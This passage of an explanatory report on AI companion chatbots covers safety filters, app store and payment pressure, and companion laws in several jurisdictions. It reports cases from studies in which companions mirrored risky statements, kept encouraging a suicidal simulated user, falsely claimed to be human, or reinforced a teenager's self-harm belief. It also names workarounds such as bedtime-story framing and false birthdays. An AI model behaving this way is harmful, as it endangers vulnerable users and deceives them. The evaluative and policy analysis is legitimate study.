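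eSafety did not test the companies' claims or judge how well their filters worked, and the companies supplied little that would help anyone else do so. Chub had no error rates for any of its tools. Nomi had stopped recording them for some tools and never knew them for others. Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI used other measures, such as how often its filters blocked something.

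### What changed, and where users went

Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s on 25 November 2025, after a transition period that began with a limit of two hours a day (Fortune, 2025). It introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026. Child safety advocates praised the age limit, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes questions about how the company would verify ages. Researchers writing in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) argue that the age limit ended playful and creative experiments as well as dangerous conversations.

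Chai stopped offering free chats in Australia on 8 March 2026. Requiring a subscription may deter children who have no way to pay, but it doesn't verify age. Chai also began redirecting messages linked to certain harms and upgraded its user reporting system.

Nomi gave every companion a hidden instruction to reject child abuse content and the encouragement of self-harm. The instruction works only to the extent that the model follows it. Nomi also reported better detection of both kinds of material and promised further age checks. eSafety considers the age-related changes at these services positive, but the companies themselves reported most of them.

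Chub withdrew from Australia altogether on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was discussing child protection with it, according to the regulator's *Key Issues Brief* (2026). eSafety still sent Chub a formal notice two weeks later because the service could have returned.

Nobody has published figures on where Chub's Australian users went, and their number is uncertain. In eSafety's survey, 0.4% of children aged 10 to 17 had ever used Chub, which would be about 10,000 nationally, but that estimate is based on about eight children in the sample. There is no comparable figure for adults.

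Some users probably turned to a VPN, since a block like Chub's typically depends on the user's internet address. The Star's *Australians reach for VPNs, find porn sites blocked* (2026) reports that VPN downloads in Australia nearly tripled when new age restrictions took effect the following March. That increase concerned pornography sites, so it shows that Australians knew about the workaround but doesn't show whether Chub's users adopted it. Others could have moved to a similar site, such as JanitorAI, which had about ten times Chub's traffic, or downloaded a character card and run it at home.

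There is slightly more evidence about the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of them asking for alternatives. The threads show that many looked for another service, but not how many switched to one or whether it was more dangerous than Character.AI.

### What two filters let through

Suppose Juno's company receives 1,000 attempts to get a harmful reply, and the model complies with every attempt that reaches it. A prompt filter that misses 10% lets 100 through. An output filter that misses 20% of harmful replies then lets 20 of those 100 reach the user, provided its errors have nothing to do with the first filter's. The combined miss rate is

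0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%.

In practice, the same attempts may get past both filters. In the worst case, the output filter misses all 100 attempts that got past the prompt filter. The output filter's own miss rate can still be 20%, because if tested separately on all 1,000 attempts, it would miss those 100 and another 100 that the prompt filter stops. All 100 harmful replies then reach the user, so the combined miss rate is 10%, the same as with the prompt filter alone.

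To find the true combined failure rate, the company has to measure how often the output filter fails on attempts that the prompt filter missed. If the output filter fails on half of them, the combined rate is 5%. Testing each filter separately can't provide this number.

The two filters are likely to make the same errors if they were trained on similar examples. A user may get past both by disguising a request as a bedtime story or by using slang missing from both sets of examples. The company could reduce the overlap by making the filters different, for example by having one check single messages and the other the whole conversation.

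The model's own refusals can act as a third barrier. The average role-play model in Zhao and colleagues' study refused about three-quarters of harmful instructions. If such a model replaced the fully compliant one, and all the errors were independent, the 2% would fall to about 0.5%. But the errors may not be independent, since the bedtime story that got past the filters might also get past the model.

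### False alarms and fiction

Most messages to a companion are harmless, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose users send Juno's company a million messages a day and 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false. If one reviewer can check 500 alarms a day, the company needs 22 reviewers, more than three times the size of Chai's entire safety team.

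The company can make the filter less sensitive, but then it will miss more people in danger. It could also match the response to the filter's score. An unnecessary helpline panel is a small annoyance, so it can appear at a low score. Ending the conversation or having a stranger read it should require much stronger evidence.

Filters make more errors with fiction, because a detective story contains threats and a good tragedy contains despair. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, warn that a world with only inoffensive characters would lack depth, and don't recommend eliminating every unsafe conversation. AI Dungeon's players had earlier become angry when a filter wrongly flagged their stories.

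Chai rejects sentiment analysis, which assesses whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". Its alternative is intent classification, which tries to work out what the user wants from the conversation.

Chai is right that tone is a poor measure of danger. A user writing a funeral scene may be in a good mood, and a suicidal user who has decided to act may sound calm or even cheerful. But Chai and eSafety disagree partly because eSafety uses "sentiment analysis" more broadly, to include language models that interpret context and coded language and detect when a conversation is turning towards self-harm.

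Intent is also hard to classify in fiction, because people sometimes express real intentions through a character. Juno's listener may mean what he says about his last call precisely because the radio show lets him say it indirectly. Chai's argument is a good reason not to block sad stories, but a weaker one for not tracking how a user's messages change over several days.

Nomi gave a different reason for having no separate sentiment analysis. It said a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy. This makes the safeguard part of the model again, so it could fail along with the model's other judgements.

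### What safeguards cost a service

Automatic filters are probably cheap. Suppose a filter costs 20 cents per million tokens and checks 1,000 tokens of recent conversation each time. For a user who sends 100 messages a day, checking every message and every reply would take 200 checks and cost about 4 cents a day. That is a tenth of what Juno's company would pay to feed her card and chat history to the uncensored role-play model described earlier. Human reviewers cost far more.

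Losing customers may cost a service even more. Wei and colleagues note that character platforms commonly fine-tune existing models to be more consistent and less restricted, including in sexual conversations. A service that sells unfiltered conversation has a commercial reason not to add filters. Other services may also hesitate to interrupt an absorbing conversation, because a listener who follows Juno's advice to call a friend may stop writing to her for the night.

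It is unclear how much such incentives contribute to harmful replies. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, by researchers at Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, describes companion products as designed to maximise engagement, but its data can't isolate the effect of that design.

Outside pressure can lead a companion service to accept a smaller audience. Character.AI attributed its age limit at least partly to scrutiny from regulators. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, put its website traffic at about 184 million visits a month around that time, so the company was giving up part of a large audience. A developer with a few thousand users attracts less scrutiny. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Noé Campo's moderation tool flagged one conversation on Seewa AI as possible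 child abuse material, though the Bureau hadn't verified the exchange. On such a small service, one person may decide both how strict the tool is and what to do about the conversations it flags.

### Do the safeguards work?

Recent tests found frequent failures on services that had safeguards. The tests compared whole services and models rather than one service with its filters on and off, so they don't show how much the safeguards reduced failures.

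In the broadest test, Wei and colleagues put 5,000 difficult safety questions to 200 characters on each of 16 platforms, including Character.AI and Chub. An automated judge rated 65.1% of the platforms' answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% for a group of ordinary open and closed models. The researchers called the platforms' refusals and adult-content filters "not very effective". Each question started a new chat, though, so the results are weak evidence about long relationships.

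Characters on the same platform also differed in safety, and the differences correlated with features such as personality, occupation and relationship to the user. Wei and colleagues used these features to train a program that identified the less safe characters with an F1 score of 0.81. This score combines the share of flagged characters that were less safe with the share of less safe characters that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. A service could use such a program to review characters before publishing them, whichever model runs them.

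Longer conversations produced a different kind of failure. Juneja and Lomidze tested Character.AI with nine simulated users and rated 35.7% of its replies harmful. As in their tests of Replika, harm was most common when a character supported or mirrored a risky statement. A filter for hostile or explicit language would probably miss these replies because they sound kind.

The Singapore researchers tested Character.AI and Replika between May and July 2026, after Character.AI had told eSafety about its filters. The companions gave a crisis referral in only 5.4% of conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, and in 17.9% of conversations with those who were planning suicide. General-purpose chatbots gave one in 82.9% and 96.7% of these conversations, respectively.

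The way Character.AI triggers referrals may explain part of this gap. The company told eSafety that it matched users' messages against a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm. The simulated users often spoke indirectly, and some of their language reflected Singapore's mixture of English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, so many of their messages may have contained none of the listed terms. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

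In one conversation, a simulated middle-aged man described his suicide plans to Character.AI's friend persona. A content filter interrupted only at turn 18 of 20. The chat resumed at the next turn, the persona continued to encourage him, and he never received a crisis referral. The service could fix part of this without changing the model, by keeping the persona off once the filter interrupts and showing a helpline instead.

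Recognising a crisis doesn't ensure a safe response either. xAI's general-purpose chatbot, Grok 4.3, fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five red flags. A single reply could account for several of these. In one reply, it referred a teenage girl to two crisis lines but also reinforced her belief that everyone's life would be easier if she disappeared. These results count against Nomi's argument that a model's ability to recognise distress can replace separate safeguards.

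Filters designed for companions may do better than general-purpose ones. Liao and colleagues built one, CompanionGuard, from conversations in which a model had behaved harmfully. They cut each conversation just before the first harmful reply to make a safe example, and just after it to make an unsafe one, so the filter learned to find the point where a conversation turns harmful. Its F1 score, averaged across categories, was 68.31 out of 100, compared with 37.36 for OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-safeguard-20B. The result is promising, but CompanionGuard still makes many errors, and it learned from simulated users who were deliberately pushing for harmful replies.

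The same study shows why a service has to check every reply. The share of conversations with harmful behaviour rose from 9.80% with one turn to 28.14% with seven. In seven-turn conversations, 83.58% of the failures began after the first reply. This doesn't prove that models become less safe as a conversation goes on, because more turns also give them more chances to fail. If every reply carried an independent 9.8% risk, about 51% of seven-turn conversations would go wrong.

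Studies of real users are rarer. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) recruited 102 experienced role-players in Australia and built a platform modelled on Character.AI. Participants chatted with characters daily for a week, then stopped for a week. Those who began with problems such as depression, loneliness or social anxiety often felt better while chatting, but afterwards their moods fluctuated more, and some became more depressed. The study had no comparison group that went without a companion, so it can't establish that the chats caused these changes.

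Content flagged by the researchers' risk checks also appeared at less predictable times among these users. Every participant was an adult, so an age check would have admitted them all. Deng and colleagues recommend safeguards that adapt to changes in a user's mood and behaviour, but a service would have to monitor intimate conversations more closely and for longer to provide them.

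## Can app stores and payment companies change companion behaviour?

App stores and payment companies can push a companion service to check ages, filter replies or drop sexual content, because a service that loses its store listing or its card payments may lose most of its income. They have the most influence over who can use the service and what it advertises, much less over how a companion answers someone in distress, and almost none over a model that someone runs at home.

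### What Apple and Google allow

Apple's App Review Guidelines ban overtly sexual material. Google Play bans apps meant to be sexually gratifying, including generative AI apps. It also requires AI apps to let users report offensive output in the app. Neither store bans companions, so Juno's company could sell a flirtatious radio host in both stores and keep an explicit version on its website.

Both stores also give every app an age rating, based largely on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. This works badly for an app whose users write the characters, since the developer can't know what they will write. According to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*, Apple added a rule in November 2025 that creator apps must limit young users' access to content that exceeds the app's rating. The rule seems to suit companion apps with user-made characters,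 but apps can rely on a declared age instead of a verified one, so a child can get past the limit by entering a false birthday.

App store age ratings are often wrong. Information Age's *Apple begins App Store age checks in Australia* cites a Sydney University study that found incorrect age labels on 20% of the top 100 games in Apple's store and almost half of those on Google Play. The study covered games, but companions have had the same problem. Platformer reported in July 2025 that xAI had added Ani, a sexualised anime companion, to its Grok app while Apple still rated the app 12+.

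### When a store intervenes

An app store can get a developer to discuss its safeguards by holding up an update. In an early case in 2023, Apple delayed an update to BlueMail, an email app rated 4+, because the update used ChatGPT to help write messages. MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023) reports that Apple asked the developer to raise the rating to 17+ or add content filtering. Apple approved the update after the developer assured it that the app had content moderation. That assurance didn't show that the moderation worked, and an email assistant is much easier to filter than a companion.

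According to Megan Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI's App Store rating was 12+ until about July 2024, when it rose to 17+. Her son had died that February. A higher rating gives parents more information, but it doesn't change what a character writes. It also stopped few children at the time because Apple enforced ratings only on devices with parental controls turned on, as eSafety points out.

Removal is an app store's harshest measure. Talkie, MiniMax's companion app, disappeared from Apple's US store in December 2024, when it was among the most popular AI apps in the country. MiniMax cited unspecified technical reasons, so other developers couldn't learn from the case what to change.

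### Why review says little about the model

Apple's staff check every app to confirm that it "does what it says it does", according to Apple's *Online safety*. That is a reasonable test for a self-contained app such as a calculator, but a companion app is mostly a screen for sending and receiving messages, and the model that writes the replies runs on a server.

Suppose Juno's company submits its app in March with a cautious model behind it, and Apple approves the app. In April the company switches to an uncensored role-play fine-tune because it costs less or keeps users chatting longer. The app on the phone has not changed, so the company has no new version to submit. Juno's name, portrait and store description also stay the same.

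Review would be weak evidence even without a switch. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply to 1% of messages, at random, and a reviewer sends 30. The chance that the reviewer sees no harmful reply is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, or 74%.

A reviewer who only makes small talk with a companion would probably miss its dangerous replies, because most of them come in response to particular messages, often late in a conversation.

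Some rules cover changes made after approval. MacRumors' *Apple Now Blocks 18+ App Downloads in Australia, Brazil, and Singapore* (2026) notes that developers must in some cases tell parents when a major update adds functionality, and that a child then needs permission again. A new model could change a companion more than a new feature would, but Apple would struggle to detect the change unless the developer reported it.

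App stores could test live companion apps. Wei and colleagues sent questions to characters on 16 platforms without the companies' help, and Apple or Google could do the same every few months with simulated users. The stores could also require features that work with any model and are easy for a reviewer to check, such as a helpline panel. Google already requires one such feature, a reporting button.

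### Australia's deadline for app stores

Before the recent changes, 2% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion app intended for people aged 18 or over, according to eSafety's 2026 survey. That is about 39 of the 1,950 children surveyed, which would be roughly 50,000 nationally. Since 8% had used any companion, about a quarter of young companion users had used an adult one. The survey asked whether children had ever used such an app, so the figure includes those who used one only once.

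Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes now give app stores part of the responsibility. Most of the rules took effect on 9 March 2026, but stores had until 9 September to assess their risks and introduce age checks for apps rated R18+, Australia's adults-only classification. Stores must also make sure apps have appropriate ratings, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. The codes separately require age checks from companion services that can generate explicit or self-harm material. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, the same as for model hosts.

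Apple acted early, blocking downloads of 18+ apps in Australia from 24 February unless it could confirm that the user was an adult. It could often do this without asking the user, from a credit card on file or the age of the account. It added stricter checks in September, and by December Australians could choose between a credit card, an identity document and a selfie (Caruana 2026, *iOS 27.2 lets you confirm you're an adult with a selfie*).

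For the selfie, the user turns their head slowly so that the phone captures four angles. Models on the phone and on Apple's servers then estimate the user's age. Apple says that nobody can see the images and that it deletes them afterwards. People who skip the check can keep using the phone but can't download 18+ apps. Apple also turns on its web content filter for them, as it does for children.

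Other stores have taken different approaches. Microsoft announced checks for its Australian stores in August, according to ShareRing, which sells identity technology. Google instead expanded a tool that tells an app a user's age range. Ernicke reports in *Google Play* that the tool supplies an age group rather than a date of birth, and only when the app requests it. ShareRing describes this as a signal for developers, not a barrier to downloading. Juno's company could use the tool to keep children out, but a company that wants teenage customers has little reason to request users' age ranges.

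The most visible effect so far has been on a website, Pornhub, which blocked explicit content in Australia in March in protest at the new rules. *Pornhub is back in Australia* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the site reopened on 7 October to people who had confirmed their age on an Apple device. Its owner, Aylo, called Apple's approach one of the hardest to get around. Aylo has an interest in saying so, because Apple's check saves it the cost of collecting identity documents. Meta has a similar interest. *Australia social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August Meta asked for the operating system or app store to check age once, instead of every platform doing so.

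Their argument still has some merit. One check by Apple means that fewer small companies hold copies of people's passports, which matters because companion services have leaked intimate data. The default web filter could also block companion sites that have no app, if it recognises them as adult, though it might miss a site where ordinary-looking characters turn explicit after ten messages.

Nobody has yet published figures on whether fewer children now use adult companions. eSafety's 2% figure appeared in March, only weeks after Apple's first checks, so a repeat of the survey would be a useful comparison. The regulator may also press the stores to go further. Nemko Digital's *Australia AI Age Verification Crackdown Targets Apps* (2026) reports that eSafety was prepared to make app stores and search engines block AI services that did not comply.

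### App store laws in the United States

Several US states have passed laws that apply well beyond adult apps. Texas requires stores to verify every user's age and to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or buys something inside it. Developers must also say which of four age groups their app suits.

The Texas law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in December 2025 a federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked it as a probable violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He compared it to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door. An appeals court let Texas enforce the law from late May while it considered the case. On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to step in and gave no reasons (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). None of these orders settled whether the law is constitutional.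 The appeals court scheduled a hearing for early August, and Apple's guidance of 26 October still listed Texas among the places where it asks for confirmation of age.

| State | Start | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Enforceable since late May 2026 | Under challenge in court; attorney general can enforce it |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | Covers existing accounts as well as new ones |
| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Covers existing accounts and pre-installed apps; enforced through private lawsuits |
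| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | Covers apps on other connected devices; no private lawsuits |

The later dates come from Loeb & Loeb's *Children's online privacy* (2026), which also notes that California instead makes operating systems collect ages and pass them on to apps. In Utah, the technology trade group CCIA sued the attorney general over the law in February and later dropped the case. Deseret News (2026) emphasises that legislators had strengthened the law in the meantime. But they had also left enforcement entirely to private lawsuits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). That change probably made a case against the attorney general harder to sustain.

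These laws could give parents their first sign that a child wants a companion. Sewell Setzer's mother, for example, would have had to approve the download of Character.AI. But the laws treat a companion much like a weather app, and a parent who sees a cheerful picture of a radio host may well approve it. Approving the download also doesn't let the parent see what Juno writes three months later. Some teenagers have parents who would refuse any app that discusses sexuality or abuse, so a rule meant to block harmful companions could also keep useful information from them.

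### Routes around the stores

The easiest way around an app store is a web browser, because a phone can open a companion site without Apple or Google reviewing it. Chub, for example, began as a website. Many services offer both an app and a website, so removing the app may only send users to a version with fewer restrictions.

Android users can also install apps from outside the official store. In the European Union, the law requires Apple to allow rival stores on iPhones, and in February 2025 one of them, AltStore PAL, began offering a pornography app. Apple had checked the app for security problems, as it does for all software in rival stores, but said it did not approve of the content.

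General chat clients are harder for app stores to police because, like SillyTavern, they work with any model and any character card. A reviewer might see the app answer a cooking question using a model with safeguards. Juno's listener could install the same app, connect it to an uncensored fine-tune and load her card five minutes later. A store that banned these clients would also take them from programmers, researchers and people who want to keep medical questions off a company's servers.

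At home, the stores have no role at all, because users get neither SillyTavern nor the model files from them.

| How someone reaches Juno | What the app store can do | What payment companies can do |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Rate, restrict or remove it | Put pressure on the company's other sales |
| Subscription website | Nothing, though a device's web filter may block it | Refuse to handle its payments |
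| Free website | Nothing, though a device's web filter may block it | Little, unless the site sells something else |
| General chat client with a rented model | Review the client | Put pressure on the company that rents out the model |
| Model on a home computer | Nothing | Nothing |

### Pressure through card payments

Payment companies can reach subscription websites that app stores can't. When a listener pays for Juno by card, a processor handles the transaction, a bank holds the company's merchant account, and a network such as Visa or Mastercard sets the rules both must follow. Any of the three can object. A small company usually deals only with the processor, so it may never speak to the network whose rules it is accused of breaking.

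Civitai, the image-model host, shows how strong this pressure can be. In April 2025 it tightened its rules on sexual content to satisfy payment companies. Its card processor still cut it off in May because the site continued to allow AI-generated adult material. That month Civitai banned models made to depict real people, citing both payment companies and new laws. The ban removed a major source of non-consensual sexual images, which years of complaints had failed to do. Volunteers then moved many of the deleted models to Hugging Face, so the pressure changed Civitai's conduct more than it reduced the supply of these models.

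Game stores went through something similar that July, after Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about rape and incest. Valve, which runs the Steam store, removed many adult games and added a rule against content that might break its payment processors' standards. Itch.io, a store popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. This affected thousands of works, including many unrelated to the campaign's complaints. Itch.io restored free ones about a week later.

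The companies disagreed about who was responsible. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or demanded any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve answered that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly, and that payment processors had rejected Valve's policy of selling legal games, citing a Mastercard rule about brand damage. Both accounts could be true, since Mastercard may set a vague rule that processors apply strictly, but developers whose games were removed had nobody to appeal to.

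A companion service that sells subscriptions by card depends on the same companies. Suppose Juno's company has 5,000 website subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and explicit chat attracts 30% of them. Dropping explicit chat would cost at most $15,000 a month, while losing card payments could cost nearly all of the $50,000 that subscribers pay. The company would probably drop explicit chat if payment companies demanded it, even if everything it sold were legal.

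It is less clear that giving in would make Juno safer. A processor sees the website, the terms of service, complaints and disputed charges, but not the conversations. The company could satisfy the processor by deleting explicit pictures and blocking sexual words. Neither change would affect a reply that encourages a suicidal user, and a word filter might stop someone from talking about a sexual assault. Existing card rules also fit text poorly. For example, Mastercard has required adult sites since 2021 to confirm the age and consent of the people shown in their material, but no people are shown in a text role-play.

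Payment pressure can also move the risk elsewhere. A service that can no longer accept cards may take cryptocurrency, as Civitai did, or become free and make money from advertising or users' data. If customers switch to SillyTavern, payment companies can't put pressure on the project, because it doesn't even take donations.

### Reach without much accountability

The case for using app stores and payment companies is that they can act quickly and across borders. A regulator may need months to reach a small developer abroad, whereas Apple can remove the developer's app from every country in an afternoon. That speed is valuable against a service that sells sexual role-play about children, because few people would defend the lost content and the seller may ignore letters from regulators.

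The same power is much harder to justify when it is used against lawful adult role-play. Neither users nor their elected representatives set Apple's guidelines or Mastercard's standards, and a company worried about its reputation has little reason to protect an unpopular hobby and loses almost nothing by blocking too much. Users who lose a companion they have had for three years may be badly hurt, as Replika's users were, but they have no contract with the card network and no say in its decision.

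Age checks also have drawbacks for adults. Apple doesn't accept debit cards as proof of age, and some adults have neither a credit card nor current identity documents. The selfie option helps them, but an age-estimation model will make the most mistakes with people close to 18. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, objects more broadly that people shouldn't have to hand over personal data to use the internet. Apple partly addresses this objection by deleting the selfie. CCIA also has a financial concern, because it represents technology companies that would have to pay for the checks.

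A store or processor could reduce the damage by publishing a specific rule, telling the service which conduct broke it and allowing time for an appeal, except where the material sexualises children. Juno's company could act on a notice that her app showed no helpline in 18 of 20 test conversations about suicide, whereas a notice that she posed a risk to the brand would give it reason only to remove whatever looked embarrassing.

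## Whom do companion chatbot laws reach?

Companion chatbot laws mainly bind the company that offers a companion to users. They seldom reach a volunteer who publishes a role-play fine-tune, and none of the laws compared here applies to an adult who runs one at home for private use. Australia goes furthest in giving duties to model hosts. Criminal law on sexual material involving minors, however, applies to individuals as well as companies.

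Four cases show the differences. Juno's company sells her as a phone app. A volunteer made the role-play fine-tune the app uses and gave it away. A model host stores the fine-tune's files. Juno's listener, an adult, runs the same fine-tune on his own computer.

### What New York and California require now

Of the five state laws below, only the first two were in force in early December 2026.

| Law | Start | Main duties | Enforcement |
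|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Crisis protocol; regular notices that the companion is not human | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Crisis protocol; notice if users could be misled; extra duties towards known minors | Lawsuits by injured people; at least $1,000 per violation |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | 1 January 2027 | Crisis protocol; no claims to be human; no romance with minors | Attorney general |
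| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Age checks, or no "unsafe" features for anyone | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments; time limits and content rules for children | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per affected child; lawsuits by harmed children |

The two laws in force define a companion differently. California's SB 243, in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's law, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), covers only a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, considers New York's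 definition narrower. If Juno's company stopped her from asking how her listener felt unless he raised it first, she might fall outside New York's law but remain a companion in California.

California and New York both require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect these users, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Neither law limits how many of them the protocol may miss. California also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law doesn't define the phrase. A service could therefore publish a protocol that relies on a list of words and does nothing when Juno's listener types "Maybe this is my last call."

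SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue, including adults, and the threat of lawsuits may change services' behaviour more than the protocol does. Child safety groups were unimpressed, and James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of*. Its content rules for known minors are thin, covering sexual images and direct statements that the minor should have sex, but not a written romance.

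### Stricter rules for children from 2027

New York's new Article 48 is far broader than the state's first companion chatbot law. It applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature that operators may not offer to minors. These features include flattery, personal opinions, claims of a personal relationship, and the use of personal information the user gave more than twelve hours earlier.

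Another banned feature is any suggestion that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, is alive or has human emotions. Juno is a fictional human who is always glad to hear from her listener, so her whole persona would be an unsafe feature for a fifteen-year-old, as would a wizard in a fantasy adventure.

The law affects adults too, because a company that wants to keep these features must first check that a user isn't a minor. The company can take a user's word that he is under 18, but not that he is an adult. It must offer more than one way to check, at least one of which avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare, since the governor signed the bill on 28 October, about nine weeks before it takes effect.

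Under California's SB 1119, a companion chatbot operator must either determine users' ages, mainly from data that the phone or computer supplies, or give everyone the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, a child's companion will have no lasting memory and send no push notifications, and the child can use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop it from expressing romantic interest, praising the child excessively or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. A service that bars children is exempt from most of these requirements but must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

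Some of SB 1119's duties address gaps in app review and in investigations of harm. An operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a companion or changing it substantially, and a new model that materially changes performance counts as a substantial change. So Juno's company couldn't swap in an uncensored fine-tune in April and rely on the assessment it did in March. If the company knows that a child died or seriously harmed himself because of conversations with Juno, it must keep the relevant chats for at least three years. The law doesn't clearly require it to also keep the model, though an investigator would need the model to compare Juno's replies with those of the source model.

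Operators with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from independent audits until 2032. Rijo cites an estimate that 214 romantic and adult companion apps took in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $326 million. Even if one company owned them all, it would be exempt on that revenue.

Under the text of California's law, an operator faced with a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can connect the child to a crisis helpline instead of telling a parent. This is less strict than the requirement Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, that companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

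SB 1119 also seems to create a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July 2027. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. On a plain reading, then, California will have weaker rules for children on companion services in the first half of 2027 than it has now, although the crisis protocol will remain.

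OpenAI supported SB 1119, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version unless legislators amended it (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). Support from a large company isn't surprising, because companies that already pay for safeguards generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements (Parsons, *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, 2026).

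### Connecticut's exemption for model suppliers

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) addresses model suppliers more directly. It exempts anyone who provides a model to someone else, to the extent that the provider does not "solely determine" the model's use, its interface or the setting in which users encounter the model. This protects the original developer of Juno's source model and the volunteer who fine-tuned it. A model host that only stores the files should also be exempt.

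The word "solely" could lead to disputes over who is exempt. On a site like Chub, users write the characters and choose among models. The site's owner might argue that users help determine how each model is used, so the exemption covers the site too. A court would probably reject this, because nearly every companion service lets users customise something, and the exemption would then defeat the law's purpose. A clearer exemption would cover only suppliers that don't themselves offer the companion to users.

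For the services it covers, Connecticut's law addresses conduct that a refusal test would miss. A companion may not claim to be human, even when asked directly. Several companions made that claim when a journalist asked them. Operators must also have measures to prevent companions from simulating distress when a minor wants to leave, or trying to isolate a minor from family or friends. However, the crisis duty covers only messages "clearly indicating" a risk, so Juno's listener might again get no referral.

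### Federal action in the United States

Congress has done little to regulate AI, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that the order also threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous AI rules, but can't override state law as an act of Congress could. Companion services therefore still have to comply with state laws unless a court blocks those laws.

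The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry into several AI companies in September 2025 over risks to children. States can also use older laws. Eight sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026. Rijo mentions a suit by Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine against Character.AI's developer over a character that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Such cases don't depend on whether a chatbot meets the legal definition of a companion, but they still need a defendant the state can find.

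### China and Australia

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to companies that provide human-like AI services to the public. ChinaTalk reports that providers may not manipulate users of any age into emotional dependence. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use these services. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew some companion products in response.

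Fictional role-play appears to be exempt, but it is unclear how regulators will distinguish it from a "virtual close relationship". A Chinese version of Juno couldn't be a sixteen-year-old's girlfriend, but she might be allowed to play the sidekick in a detective story, as long as the sidekick and the detective didn't become romantically involved.

eSafety enforces Australia's age-check codes against companion services. Separate rules on illegal material apply to model hosts and led to Hugging Face's new terms for uploaders. The volunteer therefore has a duty in practice to limit misuse, but it comes from the host's terms rather than directly from the law, and the likely penalty is losing an account.

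Parliament added a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, in November 2026. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), covers risk assessments, age assurance, and design features that have "negative behavioural impacts". Rules about design could suit companions better than rules about content, since a companion can encourage dependence without writing anything explicit. Witnesses disagreed about how clear the duty was, what it would cost, and which services it should cover. The Act is too new for enforcement to have settled these questions.

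### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products built on them. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Someone who fine-tunes such a model can become the provider of a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

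Suppose Juno's source model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the original took

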